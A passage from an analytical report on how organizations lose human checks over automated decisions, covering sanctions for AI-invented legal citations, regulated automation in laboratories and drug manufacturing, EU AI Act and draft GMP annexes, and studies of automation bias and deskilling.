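After the judge demanded an explanation, Butler Snow paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to investigate. Morgan Lewis's team of 28 lawyers verified more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. The review is unusually good evidence that the errors were isolated, but much weaker evidence that the group had been checking its work, because unchecked citations copied from sound briefs would also have passed.

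Manasco publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that they also had to disclose the order to others. Manasco released the firm without a sanction, finding that it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct.

A limit in Rule 11 may have helped the firm. The rule normally makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations, but it does not cover motions about discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial), and both motions concerned discovery. Manasco had to use the court's inherent power instead, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. Under that test, Butler Snow's warnings and policy counted heavily in its favor. They would be weaker evidence that the policy worked, because one of the firm's practice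 group leaders ran a team in which nobody was responsible for verifying a supervisor's citations.

### An outline passed between two firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, two firms worked for the same client and neither checked the AI-written citations. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, describes what happened in a sanctions order published by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025).

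A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to produce an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, who incorporated it into the ten-page brief they filed. The K&L Gates lawyers did not know AI had produced the research and did not ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two cited authorities did not exist.

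Wilner noticed the problem when he tried to read the cited decisions, some of which had persuaded him. He could not confirm two of them, so he emailed the lawyers. The same day, K&L Gates sent back a revised brief that omitted those two citations but still contained about half a dozen AI errors. In the covering email, the firm thanked Wilner for catching the errors and did not mention AI. He learned of the AI use only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath.

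A shortage of reviewers is a poor explanation for what happened after the warning. If each of the remaining 25 citations took ten minutes to check, one person could have finished in just over four hours, and K&L Gates has more than 1,000 lawyers. Its staff treated the two fakes as isolated mistakes to remove, when they were a sign that nobody had verified the research.

Wilner threw out the briefs, denied the client's request for evidence, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them. He imposed no penalty on any individual, calling the episode a "collective debacle". Two months later, Manasco sanctioned individual lawyers but not their firm. Penalizing a firm gives it a direct financial reason to organize a check, while sanctioning individuals gives each lawyer a strong reason not to trust a colleague's work. Neither order required anyone to test whether the firms' checking later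 improved.

### Orders aimed at the firm's future conduct

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, went further in *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026. According to Vaquill AI, it fined the lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practicing before it for six months, and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. The lawyers had filed a motion to correct their errors without disclosing that AI had caused them. The court indicated that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed the AI use and apologized.

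Other courts have been reluctant to require certificates from everyone. The Fifth Circuit considered but rejected a rule that would have required lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy (eDiscovery Today, *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad*, 2026). Such a certificate largely repeats what signers already promise under Rule 11. Cranford understood that promise and signed anyway, so a second signature would probably have helped only if it had prompted him to ask who had opened the cited cases.

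Knowing the rules also does not guarantee that a lawyer will check citations. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had adopted an AI policy and trained over 200 staff. When told that quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm. Confusion over who should check probably does not excuse the correction, because by then he knew which passages were wrong.

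### Checked filings and subtler errors

Charlotin calls the number of cases small, "all things considered". *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a page by the legal software company Clio, compares 955 known US cases with about 40 million filed since January 2023, or one in roughly 41,000. That comparison understates the problem because many of the 40 million cases involved no AI, and some probably never needed a legal brief. The 955 also include only errors that somebody caught, as Clio acknowledges.

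Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, or how many of those they checked, but AI use is clearly widespread. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of it in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. With use this common, the great majority of AI-assisted filings must never lead to an entry in the database. Some had careful reviewers, and others contained no error or one that nobody noticed.

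An invented case is the easiest error to find, because a search for it fails. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes a harder error to catch, a real case that does not support the point. A citation-checking service will confirm that the case exists, and a quick skim may suggest that it concerns the right area of law. The reader has to study the decision to see the mistake. Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

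Even a careful reader can miss most of the faulty citations in a brief. In *Lacey*, Wilner was looking up the decisions himself, but his first review identified only two of about nine faulty citations. One brief can't establish a general detection rate, but busier judges probably catch fewer.

### Have sanctions changed behavior?

Early penalties did not stop the number of cases from growing. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief containing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The case became famous, yet Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counts 11 US cases in 2023, 37 in 2024 and 524 in 2025. AI use was also rising quickly, so the penalties may still have prevented some errors. Manasco concluded from the continuing cases that reprimands and modest fines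 were too weak.

Some lawyers repeated the error after a personal warning. Pfefferkorn found five implicated in more than one case. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite invented cases again and then did so in the next sentence, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. These examples show a warning can fail, but lawyers who heeded a warning would not appear in the records again.

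The apparent decline during 2026 is also weak evidence for deterrence. In the same figures, courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 US cases in 2025 (19%) but only 58 of 668 in 2026 up to 27 July (9%), although Langham describes an ongoing crackdown. Disciplinary referrals fell from 11% of cases to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to penalties, and the share involving lawyers hardly changed.

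Cases involving US lawyers, whom professional sanctions should deter most, have not clearly declined either. Langham counted 256 from the start of 2026 to 27 July, or nearly nine a week. Vaquill AI counted 361 by 12 October, which implies between nine and ten a week after 27 July. Late additions may account for some of the increase.

Charlotin attributes the overall decline mostly to better AI models and tools. If that is right, the number of cases could fall without lawyers checking more. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 AI-written briefs without checking them, and one in ten contains an invented citation. If a better tool cuts that rate to one in a hundred, the number of briefs with invented citations falls from 100 to ten, but all 1,000 still went unchecked.

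## Automated decisions that regulators accept, and the conditions they set

In some settings, regulators let organizations drop a check that a person used to make. A hospital laboratory may send a blood result to the ward before any staff member has looked at it, and a drug maker may ship a sterile product without testing samples for microbes. These arrangements are declared delegation or close to it. The organization has to meet certain conditions before it starts and keep records that prove it met them.

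### Blood results released by software

A laboratory analyzer can produce thousands of results a day, most of them unremarkable. *Autoverification* lets software release the results that pass set rules and hold the rest for a person to review. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), a nonprofit that writes laboratory guidelines, defines it as using predetermined criteria to accept or reject results for automatic delivery to a patient data repository.

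Suppose an analyzer measures a patient's potassium at 5.0 millimoles per litre. The software might check whether the analyzer reported an error, whether that day's control samples gave the right answers, and whether red blood cells had burst in the tube, which raises the reading. It might then check that the result is between 3.0 and 5.8 and, in what laboratories call a delta check, that it has changed by no more than 1.0 since the last test. If yesterday's result was 3.6, the delta check holds today's, although 5.0 would be normal on its own. A technologist then has to find out whether the patient is ill or someone mislabeled the tube. Robinhood's bots did not compare a customer's answers with earlier ones.

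The main US conditions on autoverification, in which software releases test results without staff review, come from accreditation. The College of American Pathologists inspects laboratories, and the federal government accepts its accreditation in place of routine federal inspections. Its *Laboratory General Checklist* (2016) requires the laboratory director to sign a policy approving autoverification. The laboratory must define the range of results that software may release for each test, validate the process before use, and test it at least once a year and after any change that could affect the rules. The software must also apply every delta check (a comparison with the patient's earlier results) that staff would make before releasing a result by hand.

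The other two conditions apply once the system is running. The audit trail must identify every result the software released, with the date and time, and staff must have a procedure for suspending autoverification quickly. The audit trail prevents anyone from later mistaking an automatic release for a technologist's decision. A Michigan official made a similar mistake when testifying about MiDAS.

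Federal regulations are more general. Section 493.1291, which the survey guidelines of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) cover, requires an adequate manual or electronic system for getting results accurately to their destination.

Validation has to show that the software follows its rules and that the rules are right for the laboratory's patients. Staff can test the first by feeding the software made-up results and seeing which ones it holds. The second depends on whom the laboratory serves. A potassium limit that suits a general clinic may hold far too many results from a kidney ward, or release some that a kidney specialist would want checked. CLSI's *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* therefore has each laboratory customize its rules for its own patients. CLSI's *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (2019), which CLSI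 reaffirmed without changes in June 2025, adds guidance for particular branches of laboratory medicine. Quest Diagnostics' *Autoverification Policy for Hospital Based Labs* calls for a different validation plan for each type of analyzer and information system, and the laboratory director must approve each plan before the work begins.

Autoverification can also improve the human review that remains. A laboratory with 5,000 results a day and eight hours of reviewer time would have under six seconds per result if staff had to review them all. If software released 80% of the results, staff would have almost 29 seconds for each of the other 1,000. This gain depends on management keeping all eight hours of reviewer time. If management also cut that time by 80%, staff would again have under six seconds per result, and they would be reviewing the results most likely to be wrong.

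### Sterile drugs released without a sterility test

*Parametric release* means accepting that a batch is sterile because the sterilizer reached the required conditions, without testing the finished product. Manufacturers first used it for drugs that they heat with steam in sealed containers. Instruments record the temperature, pressure and time for each load, and the manufacturer compares the readings with limits it has already shown to be sufficient to kill enough microbes.

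Regulators accept batch release based on sterilization process data partly because the sterility test it replaces often misses low levels of contamination. A typical test uses 20 containers from a batch. If one container in 100 is contaminated, the sample has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of including a contaminated one. At one in 1,000, the chance is 2%. Manufacturers design steam sterilization to leave at most a one-in-a-million chance that a container holds a surviving microbe, and no practical sample could confirm that.

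Under FDA's 2010 guidance on parametric release, a firm applies for approval for each product. It must identify the critical process limits, assess the risks, and explain how it will monitor each load. European rules restrict parametric release to drugs sterilized in their final containers, so Aspen's eye products, which the plant sterilized by filtration, would not qualify. The European rules also don't let a firm use a passing sterility test to release a load that missed its process limits. Aspen's operators did something similar when they repeated a filter test until it passed.

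Parametric release fits declared delegation less closely than autoverification does, because the quality unit still reviews the sterilizer's records and decides whether to release the batch. The sterilizer's measurements replace a laboratory test and give the reviewer better evidence than the test did.

### Reading only the exceptions

The record for one batch of a drug can contain thousands of electronic entries. In *review by exception*, software checks them all against set limits and a person reads only those it flags, such as a temperature out of range, a missing signature or a changed value. The UK medicines regulator accepted this for audit trails in its 2018 guidance on data integrity, provided the firm has validated the search and decided in advance what counts as abnormal. European regulators take a similar position in the draft revision of their rules on computer systems, *Annex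 11* of the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of medicines inspectorates. The draft says that reading every audit-trail entry may not be effective and recommends targeted reviews by someone who did not do the work, normally before the batch is released.

The hypothetical tablet maker whose reviewer opened the red records and signed the green ones unread was also reviewing by exception, but it had not validated the program or changed its procedure. A firm that openly reviews by exception has to decide what a signature on a green record means. Draft Annex 11 would have systems prompt users for the meaning of a signature where needed. The tablet maker's reviewer could truthfully have signed for resolving every exception, but not for reading the green records.

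This method can miss problems because the software flags only what its rules cover. It would have flagged Aspen's nine filter tests on one batch only if someone had written a rule about repeated tests. The draft annex lists repetition first among the things audit-trail reviews should try to detect. A firm could check its rules by entering nine tests in a practice record and seeing whether the software flags them.

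### Six conditions

The accepted arrangements share six conditions, although the details differ.

| Condition | Autoverification | Parametric release | Review by exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Laboratory director | Quality unit, with the regulator's prior approval | Quality unit |
| Written scope | Range of results for each test | One product, container and sterilization cycle | List of entries and limits that trigger review |
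| Tested performance | Validation before use | Proof that the cycle kills enough microbes | Validation, including deliberately wrong entries |
| Retesting after change | Yearly and after changes to the rules | After changes, and periodically | After changes to the software or process |
| Traceable record | Mark and time on each automatic release | Temperature, pressure and time for each load | Full record, exceptions and how staff resolved them |
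| Way to stop | Staff release results by hand | Firm rejects the load | Staff read the whole record |

Each condition prevents a different failure. Without a written scope, nobody can tell a decision the organization meant to automate from one the software took over later. Test results are weak evidence about a system that has since changed. If the record doesn't separate automatic decisions from human ones, an inspector cannot count each kind. The plan for stopping the automation has to include enough people to do the work by hand, at least for a while. A laboratory that has dismissed most of its reviewers could formally suspend autoverification, but patients would wait hours for their results.

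Tested performance is probably the hardest condition to meet honestly, because the organization has to know how well the old check worked. With parametric release, simple arithmetic shows how little the old 20-container test could detect, but few organizations know as much about their human reviewers.

### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The four articles that matter most for human oversight divide responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, the organization that uses it.

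In the text adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor the system's operation. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Under Article 14, providers must design systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to suspend its use if it may present a serious risk.

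None of the four applied in December 2026. They would have taken effect for many systems that August, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. Systems built to the official standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the amendment only delayed excessive demands and left them in place.

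The Act would probably miss much of the software in the earlier cases even if it applied to them. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, as Robinhood's bots and Bank of America's three-indicator filter seem to have done. Annex III also omits drug manufacturing, so an agent that writes production procedures, as at Purolea, would not be high-risk under that list.

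Where the Act does apply, the logs may record the software's activity better than the reviewer's. Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who verified the results only when the system is used for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. For a benefits system, an inspector could ask for the names and training of the people assigned to oversee it. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires the deployer to measure how long those people spend on a case, how often they override the system or whether they would notice a planted error.

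The six-month minimum is also short. If an inspector visits every two years and the deployer keeps logs only that long, they will cover a quarter of the time since the last visit. Some of the people accused through MiDAS learned of the accusation more than a year later.

### Annexes 11 and 22

Annex 11 of the EU's drug manufacturing rules covers computer systems. The current version dates from 2011. European regulators and PIC/S published a draft replacement in July 2025, together with a new Annex 22 on AI.

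Annexes 11 and 22 were apparently still drafts in early December 2026. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), from the European Medicines Agency, sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending final texts of both to the European Commission. Annex 11 may be further from completion. In April, GMP Publishing reported that regulators had finished reviewing the comments on Annex 22 but still had to examine about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 in detail. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft.

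One requirement in draft Annex 11 could expose an undeclared hand-off. A firm would have to keep an up-to-date description of the functions it "has automated and is relying on", and periodic reviews would check that changes to the system appear in its procedures. If the description lists a decision that the procedure still assigns to a person, an inspector could find the contradiction by comparing the two documents. This depends on the firm describing its practice truthfully, and a manager who hasn't noticed the hand-off won't include it in the description.

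The draft would also make it harder to dismiss warnings the way Citigroup's trader did. Users would have to explain in a comment why they acknowledged a critical alarm, and the system would log their names and the times of the alarm and the acknowledgment. Staff would periodically review whether someone had taken appropriate action. Users could still enter the same brief comment for every alarm, but reviewers could see the repetition in the log.

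PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers models trained on data. For critical uses, which directly affect patients, product quality or data integrity, it allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. That would keep generative AI out of critical work, whereas FDA told Purolea that it could use AI agents if its quality unit cleared their output. For noncritical work, the draft would require a qualified person to make sure the output is suitable.

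Under the draft, an expert in the manufacturing process would approve the model's intended use and its passing score before testing begins. That score can't be lower than what the existing process already achieves. If inspectors now catch 92 of every 100 defective vials, the model has to catch at least 92% too. A small test couldn't establish that, because a model that catches 46 of 50 defective vials scores 92% but could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 81% to 97%. If it catches 920 of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 90% to 94%. The draft therefore requires enough test data for adequate statistical confidence. It also requires that the people who train the model have no access to those data.

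After launch, the firm would assess every change to the model, the system or the surrounding process and justify any decision not to retest. It would also monitor whether incoming data still resemble the test data. When the model's confidence in a result is low, the firm should consider having it return "undecided" instead of a prediction.

The draft allows less testing if a human makes the final decision, but the firm must then monitor that person's training and consistency "like any other manual process" and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output. This goes further than the AI Act, which requires competent overseers but not evidence that they perform consistently.

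| Rule | Records it would leave for an inspector |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Logs of system events, kept for at least six months |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Design of the oversight and stop functions; who oversees the system and their training; logs held by the deployer |
| Draft Annex 11 | List of automated functions; changes; alarms and reasons for acknowledging them; audit-trail and periodic reviews |
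| Draft Annex 22 | Approved intended use; test plan, data and results; model monitoring; operators' training, consistency and reviews |

The exclusion of generative AI may not last. Regulators received about 1,300 comments on Annex 22, and EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) describes a workshop on 30 June and 1 July to collect evidence on whether safeguards could make such models acceptable. One question for the experts was whether some critical decisions would rule out these models under any combination of safeguards and oversight. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the European inspectors' group, said before the workshop that the drafters were considering whether to judge a model by its effect on patients and products instead of its type (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*).

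### Can the conditions become paperwork?

A laboratory director can sign autoverification rules without reading them, and staff can run the same 20 easy cases every year. An inspector would still find that laboratory's file as complete as a careful laboratory's. The commentary *Draft Annex 11 Section 14* calls periodic reviews of this sort "compliance theater" and expresses hope that the revised annex will turn them into a real search for patterns in a system's failures.

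Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, identifies a point where paperwork is likely to replace evidence. A firm can't show that a model performs as well as its staff if it never measured how often the staff were wrong, and Drapeau argues that most organizations haven't. This is one writer's judgment, without survey data, but none of the earlier enforcement cases mentions a measured human error rate. A firm facing a deadline might just estimate one. Drapeau proposes a test that would add paperwork but that a reviewer could fail. It would check whether a particular reviewer, using a particular version of a system for a particular task, can spot known kinds of error, such as a made-up reference. The firm would repeat the test whenever the reviewer, version or task changed.

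Cuddy told O'Connell that inspectors at sterile drug plants may find controls in place without a clear explanation of why the firm chose them or how they fit together. He said difficulties can arise when companies treat requirements as "isolated checklist items". He was speaking generally about rules for sterile products and gave no figures.

A case that the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes in Pharmaceutical Online is better evidence that a condition can work. A European drug company used an AI tool to classify the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Its quality team approved each classification, and all of them looked reasonable. A periodic review of several months of results by site then showed that one site's problems were always rated medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile drugs, while this site did packaging. Without words such as "sterile",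 the model gave low scores to some events that should have been high-risk.

The quality team had apparently read the classifications, so reading single cases more carefully might not have helped. The periodic review found the error because it covered many decisions together. The company then required a formal change and an assessment before anyone used the tool at a site it had not been trained on, which supplied the missing written scope. Bhandari sells compliance advice, and outsiders cannot check the account because it does not name the client. One success also does not establish how often such reviews find anything.

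Laboratory inspections provide more systematic evidence, though it concerns staff rather than software. Datto (2023), in *Most common deficiencies*, puts the assessment of staff competency first in an overview of the ten problems that inspectors from the College of American Pathologists cite most often. The College's *Accreditation 2022 Top 10 Deficiencies* lists common reasons for this citation, including failure to document all six required elements of the assessment and failure to assess new staff twice a year. One of those elements is testing staff on samples whose results the laboratory already knows or an outside body can check, which is close to using seeded errors.

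These findings show that inspectors check the general claim that staff are competent. The findings can't distinguish a laboratory that skipped an assessment from one that did it and lost the form, and a list of common deficiencies can't show how often a laboratory with perfect records let its software release a wrong result.

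## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The twelve main cases differ in who had to decide, how much they had to read and how long the lapse lasted. Cigna disputes the account in its row. Robinhood, Bank of America and Pressler settled without admitting or denying the findings in theirs.

| Case | Who should have checked or decided | What software did | Load on reviewers | How long | Who exposed it | Most telling record |
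|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen | Quality unit | Stored failed tests that operators left off paper | Not published | At least two batches | FDA | Probably the filter tester's data |
| Ava | Quality unit | Stored "trial" runs outside the official record | Not published | About two years | FDA | System activity log |
| Purolea | Quality unit | Wrote procedures and specifications | Not published | Unknown | FDA | The firm's own statement |
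| Robinhood | Registered principals | Approved customers | 20 reviews a week, hundreds of thousands of approvals a month | December 2017 to 2021 | FINRA | Application times, review counts |
| Bank of America | The bank's investigators | Rejected reports of theft | About 5,200 wrong rejections a week | Eight months | Customers who sued | Internal presentation |
| Michigan | Civil servant | Issued fraud findings | No reviewer for 40,195 findings | 22 months | Claimants, lawyers, reporters | "Batch" entries in the case log |
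| Pressler | Signing lawyer | Prepared suits, with support staff | 300 to 400 complaints a day | At least 2009 to 2014 | A man it sued, then the CFPB | Time each file was open |
| Cigna | Medical director | Selected claims for denial | 300,000 denials in two months | Unknown | ProPublica | Internal documents |
| TD Bank | Compliance staff | Scanned 8% of transactions | Over 70,000 overdue alerts in 2018 | Over six years | Employees, then regulators | Coverage data, internal messages |
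| Citigroup | Trader and monitoring desk | Displayed warnings, blocked part of the order | 711 warning lines in one window | Under 15 minutes | The trader | Order and alert times |
| Butler Snow | Three lawyers | Supplied five false citations | Two motions | Habit of almost 15 years | The opponent | Failed searches for the cited cases |
| K&L Gates and Ellis George | Lawyers on the brief | Produced a research outline | 27 citations | One brief and its revision | The judge hearing the dispute | The cited cases |

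### Five patterns

Five patterns look plausible at first sight, but none of them holds across the whole table.

| Pattern | Fits | Mixed or unclear | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice changed while the rule stayed the same | Bank of America | Michigan, TD, Aspen, Ava, Purolea, Pressler, Cigna, both law-firm cases | Robinhood, Citigroup |
| Volume outgrew the reviewers | Bank of America, TD, Robinhood, Pressler | Cigna, Michigan, Aspen, Ava, Purolea | Citigroup, both law-firm cases |
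| Reviewers asked only whether the software had run properly | Robinhood, Pressler | Michigan, Cigna, Aspen, Ava | Bank of America, Purolea, TD, Citigroup, both law-firm cases |
| Telling records existed but nobody used them | Aspen, Ava, Robinhood, Michigan, Citigroup, both law-firm cases | TD, Pressler, Cigna | Purolea, Bank of America |
| An outsider found the problem | All the others | TD | Citigroup |

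Nearly every case involves a gap between a rule and what people did, which is expected because without one there would usually be no violation to publish. It is harder to show that people once followed the rule and then stopped. Only the Bank of America case gives a date for such a change. Its investigators examined disputed withdrawals until late September 2020. Robinhood's written procedure had probably never described its practice. At Ava, the procedure for trial injections changed while the practice stayed the same.

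Heavy volume works best as an explanation where someone had to judge thousands of similar items. It can't explain why K&L Gates left AI errors in its revised brief after a judge's warning, or why Robinhood skipped identity reviews that needed few staff.

Reviewers' checks were clearly too narrow in only two cases, and neither record shows that the checks had once been broader. Robinhood's principals checked that the bots had run as programmed, and Pressler's lawyer checked that each complaint matched the client's data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research that found a similar shortcut among experienced software developers working with AI agents, who assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automated checks of individual functions). TD's problem was more basic, because for years nobody there traced which payments the software scanned.

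Unread records are common in these cases, and reading them would often have taken little effort. But reading a record doesn't help if the reader misunderstands it or doesn't want to act. The Michigan official who attributed the software's decisions to an examiner had reviewed the file, and several people at TD knew about gaps in its monitoring and left them open.

Outsiders exposed the problem in ten of the twelve cases, though firms that fix their own lapses seldom appear in such records. The outsiders often had poor information. Bank of America's denial letters to Californians did not mention that it had frozen their accounts, and the CFPB found that callers were sometimes wrongly told the state had ordered the freeze.

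### Three routes to an unchecked decision

An organization can stop checking because managers decide to when the workload is heavy, because people slowly lose the habit, or because nobody there ever knew how to check.

Bank of America is the clearest case of a decision made under a heavy workload. Its staff called detailed review "unmanageable", and the bank switched to the filter on a known date. More staff would have helped there, but much less at Purolea, whose owner told FDA they had not known that process validation was required.

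Slow drift, in which competent reviewers check a little less each month, is the hardest route to document, and no enforcement record in the table shows it. The Citigroup case comes close, because one of its traders had dismissed a pop-up and sent a faulty order 18 months before the $444 billion mistake. The lawyers at Butler Snow kept nearly the same habits but got their citations from a new source.

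*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who oversee AI agents, offers better evidence of drift. Repeated success made participants see less value in continuing to check, and some did not notice at the time that they were checking less. One described asking an agent to implement something, looking at a few functions and moving on without reading the code. Participants also adjusted their checking to the stakes, so some of the reduction was deliberate and may have been sensible. Participants' own accounts can show that drift happens, but not how common it is.

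Such a reviewer may be drawing a reasonable conclusion from too little evidence. If the tablet maker's reviewer finds no mistakes in 200 of the program's decisions, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. At 600 records a week, that rate would mean nine wrong decisions.

Robinhood and Michigan both seem to have left people out by design, so they don't fit any of these routes well. Looking for the moment when reviewers became careless would miss what happened.

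### Was automation to blame?

A skeptic could accept these facts and still argue that understaffing, cost-cutting or dishonesty caused the harm, and that automation merely accompanied it. TD kept its compliance budget flat, and Purolea had many failings unrelated to AI. International Laboratories invented investigations without using software, which is why the table omits it.

The Michigan case also partly supports the skeptic, because the agency later reversed many fraud findings that it had referred to an investigator. Bridge Michigan also describes an audit that found the agency had removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic, under a later director. Managers could evidently make the same software too harsh or too lenient.

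But understaffing is usually easier to notice without automation. The tablet maker's reviewer can read 60 of the 600 records that arrive each week. Without the program, the other 540 would pile up each week, and after four weeks managers and customers would notice that the firm had 2,160 batches it could not ship. With the program, no queue forms and every record has a signature.

Bank of America faced a similar choice. Without the filter, it would have missed the legal deadlines on claims or had to credit the disputed money while it investigated. The filter let the bank keep issuing decisions without investigators, though it did not cause the shortage of them. TD's case fits this pattern less well, because managers could see its overdue alerts.

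So the skeptic is probably right about why many of these organizations lacked a working check, and wrong to treat the software as incidental.

### Experiments on why people stop checking

Enforcement records contain no comparison group, so they can't show how much software worsens a reviewer's judgment. In an experiment, researchers know which outputs are wrong and can give different people different advice, but they usually have to leave out the budgets, deadlines and managers that mattered so much at TD and Bank of America.

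*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. The suggestions were error-free for half the physicians and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the rest.

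Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. Participants didn't have to use the AI, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

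The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the trial had no untrained group either. Training did not prevent the errors, but it may have reduced them.

Sánchez also reviews an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. Real clinical systems make errors far less often than 12 times in 40, so these figures show how strongly a wrong suggestion can mislead readers, but not how often that happens in a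 clinic.

A missing alert can mislead people too. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten British screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Bank analysts could likewise take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

The results of one pathology trial look more reassuring, partly because the AI model was rarely wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists worked both with and without AI, and adopting a wrong AI answer did harm in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The model was wrong in only 120 observations, so when it was wrong, they followed it into a new mistake about one time in ten. A less accurate model could have done much more harm.

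Researchers disagree about whether time pressure worsens automation bias, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* who were short of time prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced its output. Overloaded reviewers may therefore skip a check knowingly, even if they trust the software no more than before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias also seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so a rate measured in mammography can't simply be applied to bank alerts.

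### Do people lose the skill to check?

To measure lost skill, researchers have to see how people perform without the AI. In a study that Sánchez summarizes, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced an AI detection tool. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that this before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over time.

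Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no significant fall in polyp detection after a period of AI use in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period. They found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 29.7% of procedures before the AI period and 30.0% after it.

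This weakens the case for skill loss but doesn't refute it. For the six experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The seven inexperienced endoscopists were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase.

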